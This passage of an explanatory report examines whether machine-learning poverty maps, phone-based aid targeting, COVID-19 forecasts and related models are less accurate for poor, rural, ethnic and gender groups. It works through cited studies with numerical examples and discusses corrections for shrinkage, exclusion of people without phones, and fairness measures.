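|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survey used as the reference measure | +0.56 | −0.56 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| A second, independent survey | +0.42 | −0.42 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Predicted wealth | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same predictions. The model's squared error is 2.4 times as high for the poorest fifth as for the middle fifth when groups are based on the reference survey, but the same for both when groups are based on predicted wealth.

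Survey noise accounts for the gap between 0.56 and 0.42. The poorest fifth in any survey includes some places whose measured wealth was too low by chance. Even a map that showed every place's true wealth would appear to overestimate that group by 0.14.

An aid programme that wants to know how accurate the map is in poor places should group places by the reference measure. An official deciding whether to trust the map where it shows poverty should group them by predicted wealth. Grouping places by a second survey or a census helps to show whether the map is less accurate in poor places, because it removes the effect of the first survey's noise. The real shrinkage of predictions toward the average remains.

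This model overestimates wealth most for the very poorest places, but they can still be the most likely to receive aid. Suppose a programme selects the fifth of places that the model ranks poorest. A place just inside the survey's poorest fifth has a 39% chance of selection. A place two standard deviations below the mean has an 87% chance, although the model overestimates its wealth by more than twice as much.

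### Poor, rural and single-sector economies

When extrapolating to unsurveyed areas, the models that Ru and colleagues tested in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and in economies that depend on a single sector, and underestimated it in diversified economies.

Shrinkage would produce the error in poor regions with any model. The errors in rural and single-sector areas are more informative because those groups are not defined by wealth. If the inputs identified rural areas and the training data included enough of them, training would remove the average error for rural areas. A persistent average error suggests that the inputs do not identify the group well enough or that the training data do not represent it.

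The same reasoning applies to the ten-country study, in which Aiken and colleagues' models overestimated rural wealth in all ten countries. The penalty on large weights could have contributed, because it keeps predictions closer to the overall average.

Wealth in single-sector economies may be hard to predict for another reason. A district that depends on one export crop could look much the same from above whether the crop's price is high or low. Researchers could test this by surveying single-sector and diversified areas that the map gives the same wealth index, say 30. If the surveys found an average of 26 in the single-sector areas and 34 in the diversified ones, the images would be missing something that distinguishes the two kinds of economy.

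Ru and colleagues also tried spatial methods, which can let the relationship between a model's inputs and wealth vary from place to place, or use nearby survey values to adjust a prediction. These methods improved overall accuracy, but the gains were marginal in areas where predictions were already poor, and the biases in unsurveyed areas remained.

A likely explanation is that spatial methods need surveyed places nearby, and remote areas have few. Data from neighbouring areas can also skew estimates when a poor area lies among richer ones. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found the largest errors where there was this kind of contrast. If a poor village and a very poor one look alike in the images, fitting a separate equation for their district won't distinguish them. Ru and colleagues call for more representative training data and better satellite indicators, especially for poor and rural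 regions.

Gains in overall accuracy only slightly reduce the errors for the poorest. In the idealised model above, raising R² from 0.60 to 0.65 would lower the average overestimate for the poorest fifth from 0.56 to 0.49 standard deviations.

### A survey large enough to stand in for a census

Noise in the reference measure makes errors for the poor harder to judge. If a municipality has a true poverty rate of 40% and a survey visits 25 households there, the standard error of the measured rate is about 10 percentage points. Some municipalities will look extremely poor in the survey by chance, and an accurate map will then appear to underestimate their poverty.

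Corral Rodas and colleagues avoided this problem with their Mexican stand-in for a census. They drew 500 samples from it, which gave them 500 estimates for each municipality, so they could separate bias from random error. The bias for a municipality is the average of its estimates minus its true poverty rate. The random error is the scatter of the estimates around their average. Larger samples reduce the scatter but not necessarily the bias. If a municipality is much poorer than others with similar data, a model will tend to underestimate its poverty in sample after sample.

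They used gradient boosting, a machine learning method that builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. They gave it three alternative sets of data on municipalities: census figures, publicly available geographic data, and a mix of both. They then compared the results with traditional poverty maps, including some that use household records from a census to simulate welfare for the entire population.

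Data quality mattered as much as the method. With suitable data, boosting rivalled the traditional maps in bias and squared error. With public geographic data alone, the closest of the three to how most machine learning maps work, it performed poorly against the true poverty rates and did no better than traditional methods in simulated aid programmes. In their summary for the World Bank, the researchers conclude that even the best algorithms can't do much with poor data.

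This evidence comes from one country, and the geographic data were municipal figures. Many newer maps use neural networks that learn directly from the images, and these may do better. But researchers usually validate them the same way, against noisy survey estimates, and a high R² in that comparison does not show that a map is accurate for the poorest areas.

### Correcting for shrinkage

Pettersson and colleagues (2025) tested ways to undo shrinkage in wealth maps, using about 69,000 survey clusters across Africa (30 countries according to the main text, 38 according to the table of surveys). Two of the methods are their own and need no new survey data.

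Linear calibration correction reverses the shrinkage with a single equation. Researchers set aside some surveyed places, fit the line ŷ = k y + m to the predictions and survey values there, and solve it for y:

corrected prediction = (ŷ − m) / k.

For example, with k = 0.79 and m = 7, places with a surveyed index of 10 get an average prediction of 14.9, which the correction turns back into 10.

Tweedie's correction allows for shrinkage that varies along the wealth scale. A model pulls uncertain predictions toward values that were common in its training data. Pettersson and colleagues give the example of an image that suggests an index of 80. If the model has seen only one such place but thousands with an index of around 70, it will predict something closer to 70. The strength of the pull depends on how steeply the number of places rises or falls around the prediction, so the size of the correction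 is

σ² × d log p(ŷ) / dŷ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and p is the density of the predictions. The correction is zero where the density is flat and large where it is steep. The paper's formula adds this term to the prediction and divides the result by k, but the experiments set k to 1. Adding the term without dividing would pull extreme predictions further toward the middle. Since the results show less shrinkage after the correction, the experiments presumably moved predictions in the opposite direction.

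Pettersson and colleagues compared these methods with two existing ones. Prediction-powered inference measures the average prediction error in a fresh survey and subtracts it from the average prediction, so every new study needs new interviews. A method by Ratledge and co-workers changes the training instead. It divides places into fifths by surveyed wealth and penalises the largest average error among them:

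loss = mean squared error + λ × (largest signed error in any fifth)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the error for the worst-estimated wealth group an explicit target of training.

The first comparison used simulated programmes with 51 different true effects, from −2 to +2, and a model with an R² of about 0.5. The slope in the table is how much the estimated effect rises when the true effect rises by 1, so a slope of 1 means no shrinkage.

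| Method | What it requires | Average error in the estimated effect | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 0.48 | 0.535 |
| Penalty on the worst-estimated fifth | Retraining the model | 0.37 | 0.641 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Fresh survey data, here 10% | 0.19 | 0.985 |
| Linear calibration correction | Held-out survey data | 0.05 | 1.008 |
| Tweedie's correction | Held-out survey data | 0.04 | 0.995 |

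Without correction, the slope was close to the 0.5 that the shrinkage formula predicts. Tweedie's correction was the only method whose slope did not differ significantly from 1, but the linear method's slope was off by less than 1%, which would hardly matter in practice.

The penalty method worked much better on the real African data, where it raised the slope from 0.79 to 0.99. But R² fell from 0.74–0.76 to 0.67–0.70, which is about the size of loss expected in theory. Stretching the predictions back out removes the average error for the poor, but it also stretches the random errors, so the typical prediction becomes less accurate. In the idealised model, a linear correction raises the mean squared error from 1 − R² to (1 − R²)/R², so an R² of 0.75 falls to 0.67.

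The correction also creates a new bias, because places that look very poor on the corrected map are, on average, less poor than they appear. At an original R² of 0.6, places with a corrected value of −1.40 have an average true wealth of −0.84. If a fifth of places are truly below a poverty line, 14% fall below it on the uncorrected map and 26% on the corrected one. The linear correction doesn't help a programme that selects a fixed number of places, because the ranking stays the same.

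Corrections are more useful for averages over many places, where random errors largely cancel. Pettersson and colleagues averaged wealth by district and compared the predictions with the surveys. Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 index points. In districts with at least 100 clusters, the slope reached 0.99.

They also compared villages near World Bank and Chinese aid projects with villages elsewhere, in 29 combinations of funder and sector. Tweedie's correction brought the estimated difference in wealth closer to the difference measured in surveys in 20 of the 29, and the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.57 points. When they adjusted for country, survey year and urban or rural location, the correction still removed shrinkage, but it reduced the total error only in comparisons with more than 200 villages near projects.

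Pettersson and colleagues warn that corrected predictions may still have other biases. A single correction for all of Africa also can't fully remove shrinkage that is stronger in some groups than in others.

### Do margins of error hold for the poor?

In August 2026 Pettersson and colleagues instead gave each neighbourhood a range of plausible values. Their model directly estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of each neighbourhood's plausible index values. The range between them should contain the true index 90% of the time, but it did so for only 79.5% of held-out neighbourhoods.

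They corrected this with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set the width of a range. For each neighbourhood in a separate calibration set, they computed

s = max(lower end − y, y − upper end),

which is positive if the surveyed index y lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside. They then extended every range at both ends by roughly the 90th percentile of s. Coverage, the share of neighbourhoods whose range contains the surveyed value, rose to 90.0%.

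The method guarantees that figure only for all neighbourhoods together. Pettersson and colleagues do not report coverage by wealth level, but the idealised model gives a rough estimate. At an R² of 0.75, ranges with 90% coverage overall would cover about 85% of places in the poorest fifth, 94% in the middle fifth and 85% in the richest. For places two standard deviations below mean wealth, coverage would be 77%, and nearly all the misses would be places poorer than the lowest value in their range. If places were grouped by predicted wealth instead, coverage would be 90% at every level.

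The real figures will differ, because the widths of the actual ranges vary from place to place, with no clear relation to wealth. The ranges are wide in most of North Africa, for instance, but not in Egypt. Coverage is also unproven for the continental map that Pettersson and colleagues published, because its grid cells may not resemble the surveyed places used for calibration.

The same study does show a difference in accuracy between poor and better-off neighbourhoods when a poverty line is applied. With the line at 20 on the index, single-value predictions misclassified 20.1% of the neighbourhoods below it and 13.3% of those above it. Pettersson and colleagues then calibrated the two groups separately, using the surveyed values in the calibration set to tell them apart. Their method leaves a neighbourhood unclassified if its predicted range crosses the line. The error rate fell to 5% in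 both groups, but 31% of neighbourhoods were left unclassified.

The ordinary 90% ranges cannot offer this guarantee, which applies specifically to the poor. It holds for poor neighbourhoods on average, but not necessarily for smaller groups such as the urban poor. It also requires calibration data that resemble the places where the programme will operate, so Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each new region.

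They propose that aid programmes pay neighbourhoods that are clearly below the line, exclude those clearly above it and survey the rest. They simulated this in 17 countries, with the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods eligible and a model trained only on other countries. On average, this approach delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone or paying everyone, whether the programme allowed no eligible neighbourhoods to be missed or up to 30% of them. The advantage over surveying everyone depends partly on the budget, which the simulation set equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so surveying everyone left no money for aid. The difference would be smaller with a larger budget.

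### Photographs from poorer places

Accuracy is simpler to compare across wealth groups when the model predicts something other than wealth. In 2019, researchers at Facebook tested object-recognition systems on photographs of household items and found that the systems failed more often on photographs from poorer homes. Shrinkage toward average wealth cannot explain that result, because the systems were naming objects rather than estimating wealth.

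In a later study, *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four general-purpose vision-language models to name the city shown in street photographs, using ten photographs from each of 60 cities. They classed 20 cities as developed because those cities were among the 50 with the most millionaires, so the groups reflect a city's wealth, not the income of the households in the pictures.

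| Model | Correct city, 20 developed cities | Correct city, 40 other cities | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 64.3% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.5% | 61.7% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39.7% | 33.2% | 6.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 20.2% | 7.7% | 12.5 |
| Average | 48.8% | 41.7% | 7.1 |

All four models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. The gap also depends on the question. Gemini named cities almost equally well in both groups, but it named the right country for 90.3% of photographs from developed cities and 81.7% of those from the other cities.

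The number of photographs overstates the evidence, because pictures of the same city are similar. With only 20 cities in the smaller group, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Population made a bigger difference than wealth. The models correctly named cities of more than 10 million people 52.4% of the time and smaller ones 38.5% of the time, so some of the apparent effect of wealth may come from how large or well known a city is.

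## Does accuracy differ by gender, ethnicity or age, and who is missing from the data?

A poverty map gives each village one estimate, which is the same for all the women and men who live there. Its errors can therefore be compared between villages with more or fewer women, but not between women and men. Comparing accuracy by gender, ethnicity or age requires a prediction and a reference value for each person, or at least for each household.

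### What errors for places can show

Researchers can still average a map's errors over the places where a group lives. Suppose all places have equal populations, s is the group's share of a place's population, m is its share of the whole population and e is the map's error. If each place counts in proportion to the number of group members living there, the difference in average error between the group and everyone else is

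gap = Cov(s, e) / (m(1 − m)).

For women, this gap is almost always tiny because they make up about half the population nearly everywhere. Suppose their share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across villages, and the map's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points on the wealth index. The gap then cannot exceed 0.03 × 10 / 0.25 = 1.2 points, and reaches that only if share and error are perfectly correlated. A village map will therefore show near-parity between women and men even if it is inaccurate.

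Comparing accuracy is more informative for ethnic groups, because they are often concentrated in particular areas. The comparison matters most when a programme pays whole areas, since everyone in a wrongly rejected village loses out. But an area programme can favour one group even if the map has no errors. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* simulated a programme in Nigeria that chose areas using household survey data instead of a model. Relative to their poverty rates, Hausa speakers (40.0% of Nigerians) still got too many transfers and Igbo speakers (11.2%) too few, probably because the groups live in different places.

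Error rates for places don't show how accurate a model is for individual members of a group. In an invented example, a model predicts who is poor in two districts of 1,000 people each. District A is 10% minority, and the model misclassifies 12% of its residents. District B is 50% minority, and the model misclassifies 20%. Researchers who know only these figures can't tell which of the table's three rows is correct.

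| Error rates that fit the district totals | Minority in A | Majority in A | Minority in B | Majority in B | All minority | All majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for the minority everywhere | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal within each district | 12% | 12% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| Lower for the minority everywhere | 3% | 13% | 10% | 30% | 9% | 19% |

A regression on the two districts would give the answer in the top row, but the bottom row fits the same data. Inferring individual differences from area totals is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

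### Who belongs to which group?

Even when predictions are for individuals, researchers need to know each person's group. Self-report is usually the best source. If nobody asked, researchers may use the household head's characteristics, guess ethnicity from a person's name, or assign a probability based on the make-up of the neighbourhood.

The choice of categories also affects the disparities a study finds. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI. Of these, 67% included sex, 64% race or ethnicity, and 36% age. They cite earlier work that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers, and other work in which small changes in definition doubled the measured disparity. They also note that categories from US law omit distinctions that may matter more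 elsewhere, such as caste in South Asia or language in Africa.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a share π₁ of the people labelled as group 1 really belong to it, and a share π₂ of those labelled as group 2. If mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their true group,

measured gap = (π₁ + π₂ − 1) × true gap.

With π₁ = 0.9 and π₂ = 0.7, a true gap of 15 percentage points would appear as 9. Researchers who know both shares can divide the observed gap by 0.6 to recover the true one, but this widens the margin of error.

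Wrong labels can exaggerate an accuracy gap between groups if the mislabelled people are not typical of their group. Suppose a model is right for 80% of the majority. Half of the minority have distinctive names, and the model is right for 50% of them. The other half have common names, and it is right for 80% of them. Its accuracy for the whole minority is 65%, so the true gap is 15 percentage points. If researchers infer ethnicity from names, they count everyone with a common name as part of the majority and measure a gap of 30 points.

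Mislabelling is also more common in some groups than in others. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) cites official US estimates that wrong entries on death certificates led to a 33% undercount of COVID-19 deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives, and a 3% undercount among Hispanic people.

### Tribal and lower-caste villages in India

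In *Under the Radar*, an early audit of satellite predictions by social group, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) studied scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, two legally recognised categories in India. Scheduled castes are groups that upper castes once treated as "untouchable", and scheduled tribes are indigenous peoples. They used the coordinates and night-time lights of 525,255 villages to predict poverty and electrification, and tested the models in states left out of the training data.

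Tribal villages are poorer on average, so shrinkage alone would produce errors there. Kondmann and Zhu therefore compared each village that had an above-median share of tribal residents with a similar village below the median. They matched the villages on latitude, longitude, population, electrification and actual poverty. They did the same for scheduled castes. The table shows the difference in average signed error between the two sets of villages, in percentage points.

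| Group and method | Predicted poverty | Predicted electrification |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes, linear regression | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Scheduled tribes, random forest | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| Scheduled castes, linear regression | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Scheduled castes, random forest | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The models rated tribal villages as poorer than equally poor villages elsewhere, possibly because governments invest less in their infrastructure, which leaves them darker at night. They rated villages with many scheduled-caste residents as richer than equally poor villages elsewhere, perhaps because light from richer neighbours spills into them. An aid programme using these predictions would slightly favour tribal villages and slightly disadvantage those with many scheduled-caste residents.

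These differences are small next to the models' ordinary errors. Village poverty rates had a standard deviation of 22 points and the models' R² values were 0.19 and 0.32, so a typical error was roughly 18 to 20 points. Kondmann and Zhu report very high statistical significance, but their method can use the same comparison village many times, and neighbouring villages resemble each other, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. More than half of villages have no tribal residents, so the "above the median" group includes villages with only a few. The poverty rates are themselves estimated from household assets and may be less accurate for some communities.

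### Comparing 36 sets of COVID-19 forecasts

Abrar and colleagues faced a similar problem when they audited weekly COVID-19 case forecasts by 36 research teams for 3,067 US counties, from July 2020 to October 2022. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected the forecasts, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used them in its public communications. Many counties lacked case counts by race, so the researchers could not calculate errors for each group. They instead tested whether errors were larger in counties where more members of a group lived.

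Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles. The 97.5% quantile, for example, is a number that the true count should stay below 97.5% of the time. The standard error measure for such forecasts is the pinball loss. For a true count y and a forecast f of quantile τ, it is

τ(y − f) if y ≥ f, and (1 − τ)(f − y) if y < f.

Abrar and colleagues averaged this over the seven quantiles and divided by the county's population. They then regressed the square root of the result on the county's Hispanic, Black and Asian population shares, with the White share as the baseline. They adjusted for age, some health conditions, state, type of model and phase of the pandemic.

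The multiplier on error was 1.216 for a county's Hispanic share, 0.976 for its Black share and 0.515 for its Asian share. These figures make sense if the shares run from 0 to 1, so that 1.216 compares an entirely Hispanic county with an entirely White one. A Hispanic share 10 points higher would then go with about 2% more error on the square-root scale, or 4% on the original scale. The paper instead interprets 1.216 as 21.6% more error for every 1% increase in the Hispanic population, which is implausible because a county with a Hispanic share 50 points higher would then have about 18,000 times the error. The Asian figure extrapolates far beyond most of the data, since the median county is only 0.7% Asian.

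In a separate regression, errors measured on a square-root scale were 2.7% higher in small and medium metropolitan counties than in large ones, and 6.5% higher in small-town and rural counties.

| Type of model | Extra error, Hispanic compared with White | Extra error, small-town and rural compared with large metropolitan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Compartmental (tracks susceptible and infected people) | 23.5% | 6.6% |
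| Statistical | 21.3% | 9.7% |
| Deep learning | 19.3% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble (combines several models) | 18.3% | 5.3% |

The Hispanic figure was 18.5% for models that used data on people's movements and 31.2% for those that did not. This is some evidence that better inputs can narrow a gap, although the two sets of models also differed in other ways.

The gaps varied much more over time than between types of model. The Hispanic gap fell from 102% in the first phase of the pandemic to −8% in the fifth, and the Asian gap ranged from −89% to +387%. This variation over time complicates comparisons between individual teams. Abrar and colleagues give two examples of the ratio between a model's error in mainly Hispanic counties and its error in mainly White ones. One team submitted 53,284 forecasts and had a median ratio of 1.28, while another submitted 80,704 and had a median ratio of 1.59. If the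 forecasts covered different weeks, timing may explain part of the difference.

The regressions also treat about 1.5 million forecast errors as independent although they come from only 3,067 counties, so the uncertainty is greater than the paper reports. The results exclude American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders because too few counties had enough residents from these groups.

### Phone-based aid in Togo

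Phone records allow a more direct comparison, because the model makes a prediction for each subscriber. In a 2022 study of Togo's cash programme, Aiken and colleagues compared groups by seven characteristics of the household head: gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They also tested a combined "vulnerable" category for heads who were female, over 60, disabled or single, or who had more than five children.

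For their audit, Aiken and colleagues used 4,171 households from a national survey in 2018 and 2019 that they could match to phone records. They simulated a national programme for the poorest 29% by consumption. For each group, they calculated over-selection (the share selected minus the share truly poor) and the distribution of errors in rank.

They found that the phone-based method did not wrongly exclude women by systematically ranking them too high in wealth. They also found no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household, although accuracy differed slightly between groups.

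They made the same comparison for other ways of choosing recipients. No method selected every group in proportion to its poverty, even though none used group membership as an input. The largest disparities came from geographic targeting, which pays everyone in the poorest areas. This fits the Nigerian result, since choosing an area also means choosing the groups that live there. Geographic targeting was also slightly less accurate overall. It reached 45% of the poorest when selecting prefectures and 48% when selecting the smaller cantons, compared with 50% for the phone-based method. A proxy means test reached 63%, but Togo did not have the data to use one.

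The results are reassuring but limited. Women in households headed by men are counted under "men", and only 28% of survey respondents were women. The survey also did not record whose phone number a household had given, so the phone records for a household headed by a woman may be her son's.

The sample was too small to rule out moderate gaps. If women headed 28% of the matched households, and these were as likely to be poor as households headed by men, the audit included about 340 poor households headed by women and 870 headed by men. With exclusion error rates near 50%, a sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 percentage points, and clustering would make the smallest detectable gap larger.

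The audit also simulated a national programme, but the real one paid people in the 100 poorest cantons. A phone survey in those areas shows that the share of women stayed about the same through the stages of registration and changed only when the algorithm chose recipients. The change is not necessarily an error, because poverty rates may have differed between the women and men who registered.

### Recent work on phones and credit

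The 2026 phone-data study by Aiken and colleagues compared urban with rural users, but its main results do not separate women from men. It covers only phone subscribers and does not assess how well the predictions would serve the whole population.

A credit-scoring audit from the same year does include gender, but it compares how explainable the predictions are, not how accurate. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Their model starts with a simple formula that a lender can explain to a customer, then adds a correction from a more complex machine learning model. If p is the simple formula's prediction and c the size of the correction, the explainable share is

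ρ = p / (p + c).

They call a prediction opaque if ρ is below 0.7. Opaque predictions were 18 percentage points more common for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more common for people with at most primary education than for people with more education. The rate was almost the same for women and men.

The formula may account for part of these gaps. A correction of 0.05 gives ρ = 0.91 if p is 0.5 but only 0.67 if p is 0.1, so the same correction makes only the lower-scoring person's prediction opaque. The model predicts whether someone has a bank account, which is probably less common among rural and less educated people. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the score. They chose bank accounts because no public African dataset on loan defaults records as many personal characteristics. The audit therefore can't show whether lenders misjudge default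 risk more often for some groups.

### People without a prediction

All of these comparisons leave out people for whom the model has no data. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, distinguishes this problem from bias by using the standard prediction equation

Y = Xβ + ε,

where Y is the outcome, X a person's data, β the weights learned from other people and ε the error. Bias usually concerns β, such as a weight that reflects past discrimination. Algorithmic exclusion occurs when X is missing, so the algorithm cannot make a proper prediction for that person.

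Tucker argues that poorer people are more likely to be excluded, because they use fewer digital services and their records are harder to link. People who often change their address or phone number may appear in a database as several people. Gaps in coverage can be very large even in rich countries. In one study that Tucker describes, researchers recruited 35,000 people and asked 14 data brokers to predict their age and gender. Each broker returned between 346 and 14,342 predictions. Exclusion isn't always harmful, since some people may not want a government or company to be able to profile them, but in an aid programme it can mean that a poor person doesn't receive the payment.

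In Togo, 65% of adults in the national survey owned a phone, including 79% of men and 53% of women. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women owned one. The model could not score about 27% of registrations for the rural programme because they came from SIM cards with no calls or texts in the preceding months. The households in the audit were also better off than those it left out. Households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not.

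To see how much this can matter, suppose the rural ownership rates apply to 10,000 women and 10,000 men. In each group, 30% are poor, and poor people are as likely to own a phone as better-off people. The model selects 30% of the phone owners in each group, including half of the poor phone owners.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with a phone | 3,300 | 7,100 |
| Poor people with a phone | 990 | 2,130 |
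| Poor people the model selects | 495 | 1,065 |
| All poor people | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Exclusion error among phone owners | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusion error among all poor people | 83.5% | 64.5% |
| Share correct among phone owners | 70% | 70% |
| Share correct among everyone | 70% | 70% |

Among phone owners there is no gap. If poor people without a phone count as missed, the gap in exclusion error is 19 percentage points. In general,

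exclusion error among all poor people = 1 − coverage × recall among those covered,

where coverage is the share of a group's poor members for whom the model has data.

The share of correct decisions stays at 70% in both groups even after people without phones are included, because they receive nothing, and that is the right decision for the 70% of them who are not poor. An audit using this measure would therefore show parity whether or not it included them.

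A better model alone could not close the gap. Even if it identified every poor woman with a phone, it would reach only 33% of poor women, less than the 35.5% of poor men the current model reaches. The real gap could be larger than in the example, because poor women may be less likely to own a phone than other women. It could also be smaller, because some people without a phone can borrow a relative's, and Togo allowed several people to register from the same phone with separate SIM cards.

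Whether to count people without phones as missed depends on the purpose of the analysis. Togo paid recipients through their phones, so people without access to one could not have been paid under any selection method. Aiken and colleagues therefore had good reason to leave these people out when they compared methods. But a government that wants to know which poor people its programme fails to reach has to include them.

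Missing people are harder to notice in phone-based maps of areas. Every area with phone traffic gets an estimate, but that estimate describes only the people whose calls are in the data. Algama and colleagues warn that their Sri Lankan data may poorly represent people without phones, people who share one and customers of other operators. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study in Afghanistan, found that low phone ownership or a lack of data from some operators can undermine phone-based selection. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) compared phone location data with a full census and found that who is missing varies by data source and place. A correction that works for one operator or app may therefore fail for another.

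The remedy is usually to collect data another way. Boston once asked residents to use a phone app that detected potholes as they drove, but poorer neighbourhoods had fewer smartphones, so they produced less data. According to Tucker, the city then had its own staff collect the data. For aid, the equivalent is to interview people without phones. Interviews may also select recipients better. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* that interview-based proxy means tests were more accurate than phone-based selection in Bangladesh and Togo.

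## Does equal accuracy make a model fair?

One argument for accuracy parity is moral. People rarely choose the model that decides whether they get aid, a loan or a medical test. If one model serves a whole country, it seems wrong for villagers to be twice as likely as city dwellers to get a mistaken decision. Another argument is practical, since a gap in accuracy often has a cause that somebody could fix, such as too little data from one group.

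The practical argument is strongest when the task should be about equally hard for everyone. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of speech recognition. Leading systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. There is little reason to think Black speakers are inherently harder to transcribe, so the likely cause is a shortage of their recordings in the training data. The paper contrasts this with risk prediction, where the groups themselves differ and a gap in error rates is weaker evidence of a problem with the model. Poverty prediction is closer to risk prediction than to speech recognition.

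Some evidence suggests that people without a stake in the matter make a similar distinction. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, showed 85 people invented cancer-prediction systems. Participants preferred a joint system with equal accuracy when separate models for two racial groups were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often rated a joint system that kept the difference as fairer. The paper is inconsistent about what happens when one group has less training data: the abstract reports more acceptance of the gap and the introduction less. The participants came mainly from a university engineering department, student housing and data science groups, so they may not resemble the people such systems serve.

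### Why the best possible model can have a gap

Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor from the available inputs is usually not equally accurate across groups. This predictor gives each person the true probability of the outcome given those inputs, so more training data would not improve it.

In an invented country, a model predicts whether a household is poor using only the state of its housing in a satellite image. Households with the same type of housing are equally likely to be poor in the city and in the countryside, but the mix of housing differs between the two. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift.

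| Housing | Chance of being poor | Best prediction | Predictions that are right | Share of city households | Share of rural households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | Not poor | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Mixed | 40% | Not poor | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Bad | 90% | Poor | 90% | 10% | 20% |

Accuracy is 84% in the city and 72% in the countryside. The model gives identical images the same prediction and makes the best prediction for each one, but it is less accurate in the countryside because rural households more often have the mixed housing that is a poor indicator of poverty. Adding whether a household is rural as an input would not help.

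Under label shift, by contrast, accuracy can differ between groups even when equalised odds holds. Suppose that 10% of city households and 50% of rural households are poor, and that in both places 60% of poor households and 10% of other households have bad housing. A model that classifies households with bad housing as poor will correctly identify 60% of poor households and wrongly flag 10% of the others in each place, so equalised odds holds exactly. Its accuracy is still 87% in the city and 75% in the countryside, because it misclassifies poor households more often and a larger share of rural households are poor.

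In this second case, knowing a household's location does change the best prediction. Only 40% of city households with bad housing are poor, so the most accurate model would flag nobody in the city. Accuracy would rise to 90% in the city and stay at 75% in rural areas, but the model would miss every poor household in the city. A more accurate model can therefore have a wider accuracy gap and be useless to an aid programme in the city.

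To find out whether differences like these explain a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose weighted evaluation. They reweight the whole population until it resembles one group in some respect, then compare the model's accuracy in the reweighted population with its accuracy in the group itself:

T = accuracy in the group − accuracy in the reweighted population.

In the housing example, giving the whole population the rural mix of housing produces 72% accuracy, the same as the actual rural accuracy. T is zero, so the mix of housing accounts for the whole gap. In the label-shift example, analysts would match the poverty rate instead, and T would again be zero as long as the model had no information about location. If T isn't zero after matching the inputs, similar-looking households may have different chances of being poor in the two places.

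Weighted evaluation can show that an accuracy gap follows from the inputs, but not that the model uses those inputs well, a serious limitation that Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a badly trained model classes all mixed housing as poor and is right about only 40% of it. Accuracy falls to 80% in the city and 60% in the countryside, so the gap grows from 12 points to 20. T is still zero, because the model is equally inaccurate on mixed housing in both places.

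Simulations mostly confirmed the theory. Giving the model group membership improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the inputs already revealed the group. Pfohl and colleagues also used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the inputs and insurance coverage differed by group.

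All of this assumes that the test data represent the population. If poor rural households are less likely to take part in a survey, for example, both the ordinary gap and the weighted one may be wrong, and the survey data may not reveal the problem.

### Levelling down

A model can also reach parity by getting worse. In the invented country above, Model X is right for 95% of urban people and 70% of rural people. A model that was right for 70% of both groups would close the gap without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Their main example is an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients.

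The hospital could first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk. That would catch more cancers but cause more unnecessary scans, which is usually a worthwhile tradeoff. Eventually, reclassifying more of them would cause too many false alarms to be justified, and a gap may remain. The only way left to close it would be to reclassify some white patients as low risk, which would miss their cancers without helping Black patients.

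Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common fairness methods, by design, raise recall in one group and lower it in the other. The methods select the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition, and changing the least certain predictions in both groups satisfies it with the least loss of accuracy. Reports often give only the remaining gap between groups, which doesn't show whether either group's recall fell.

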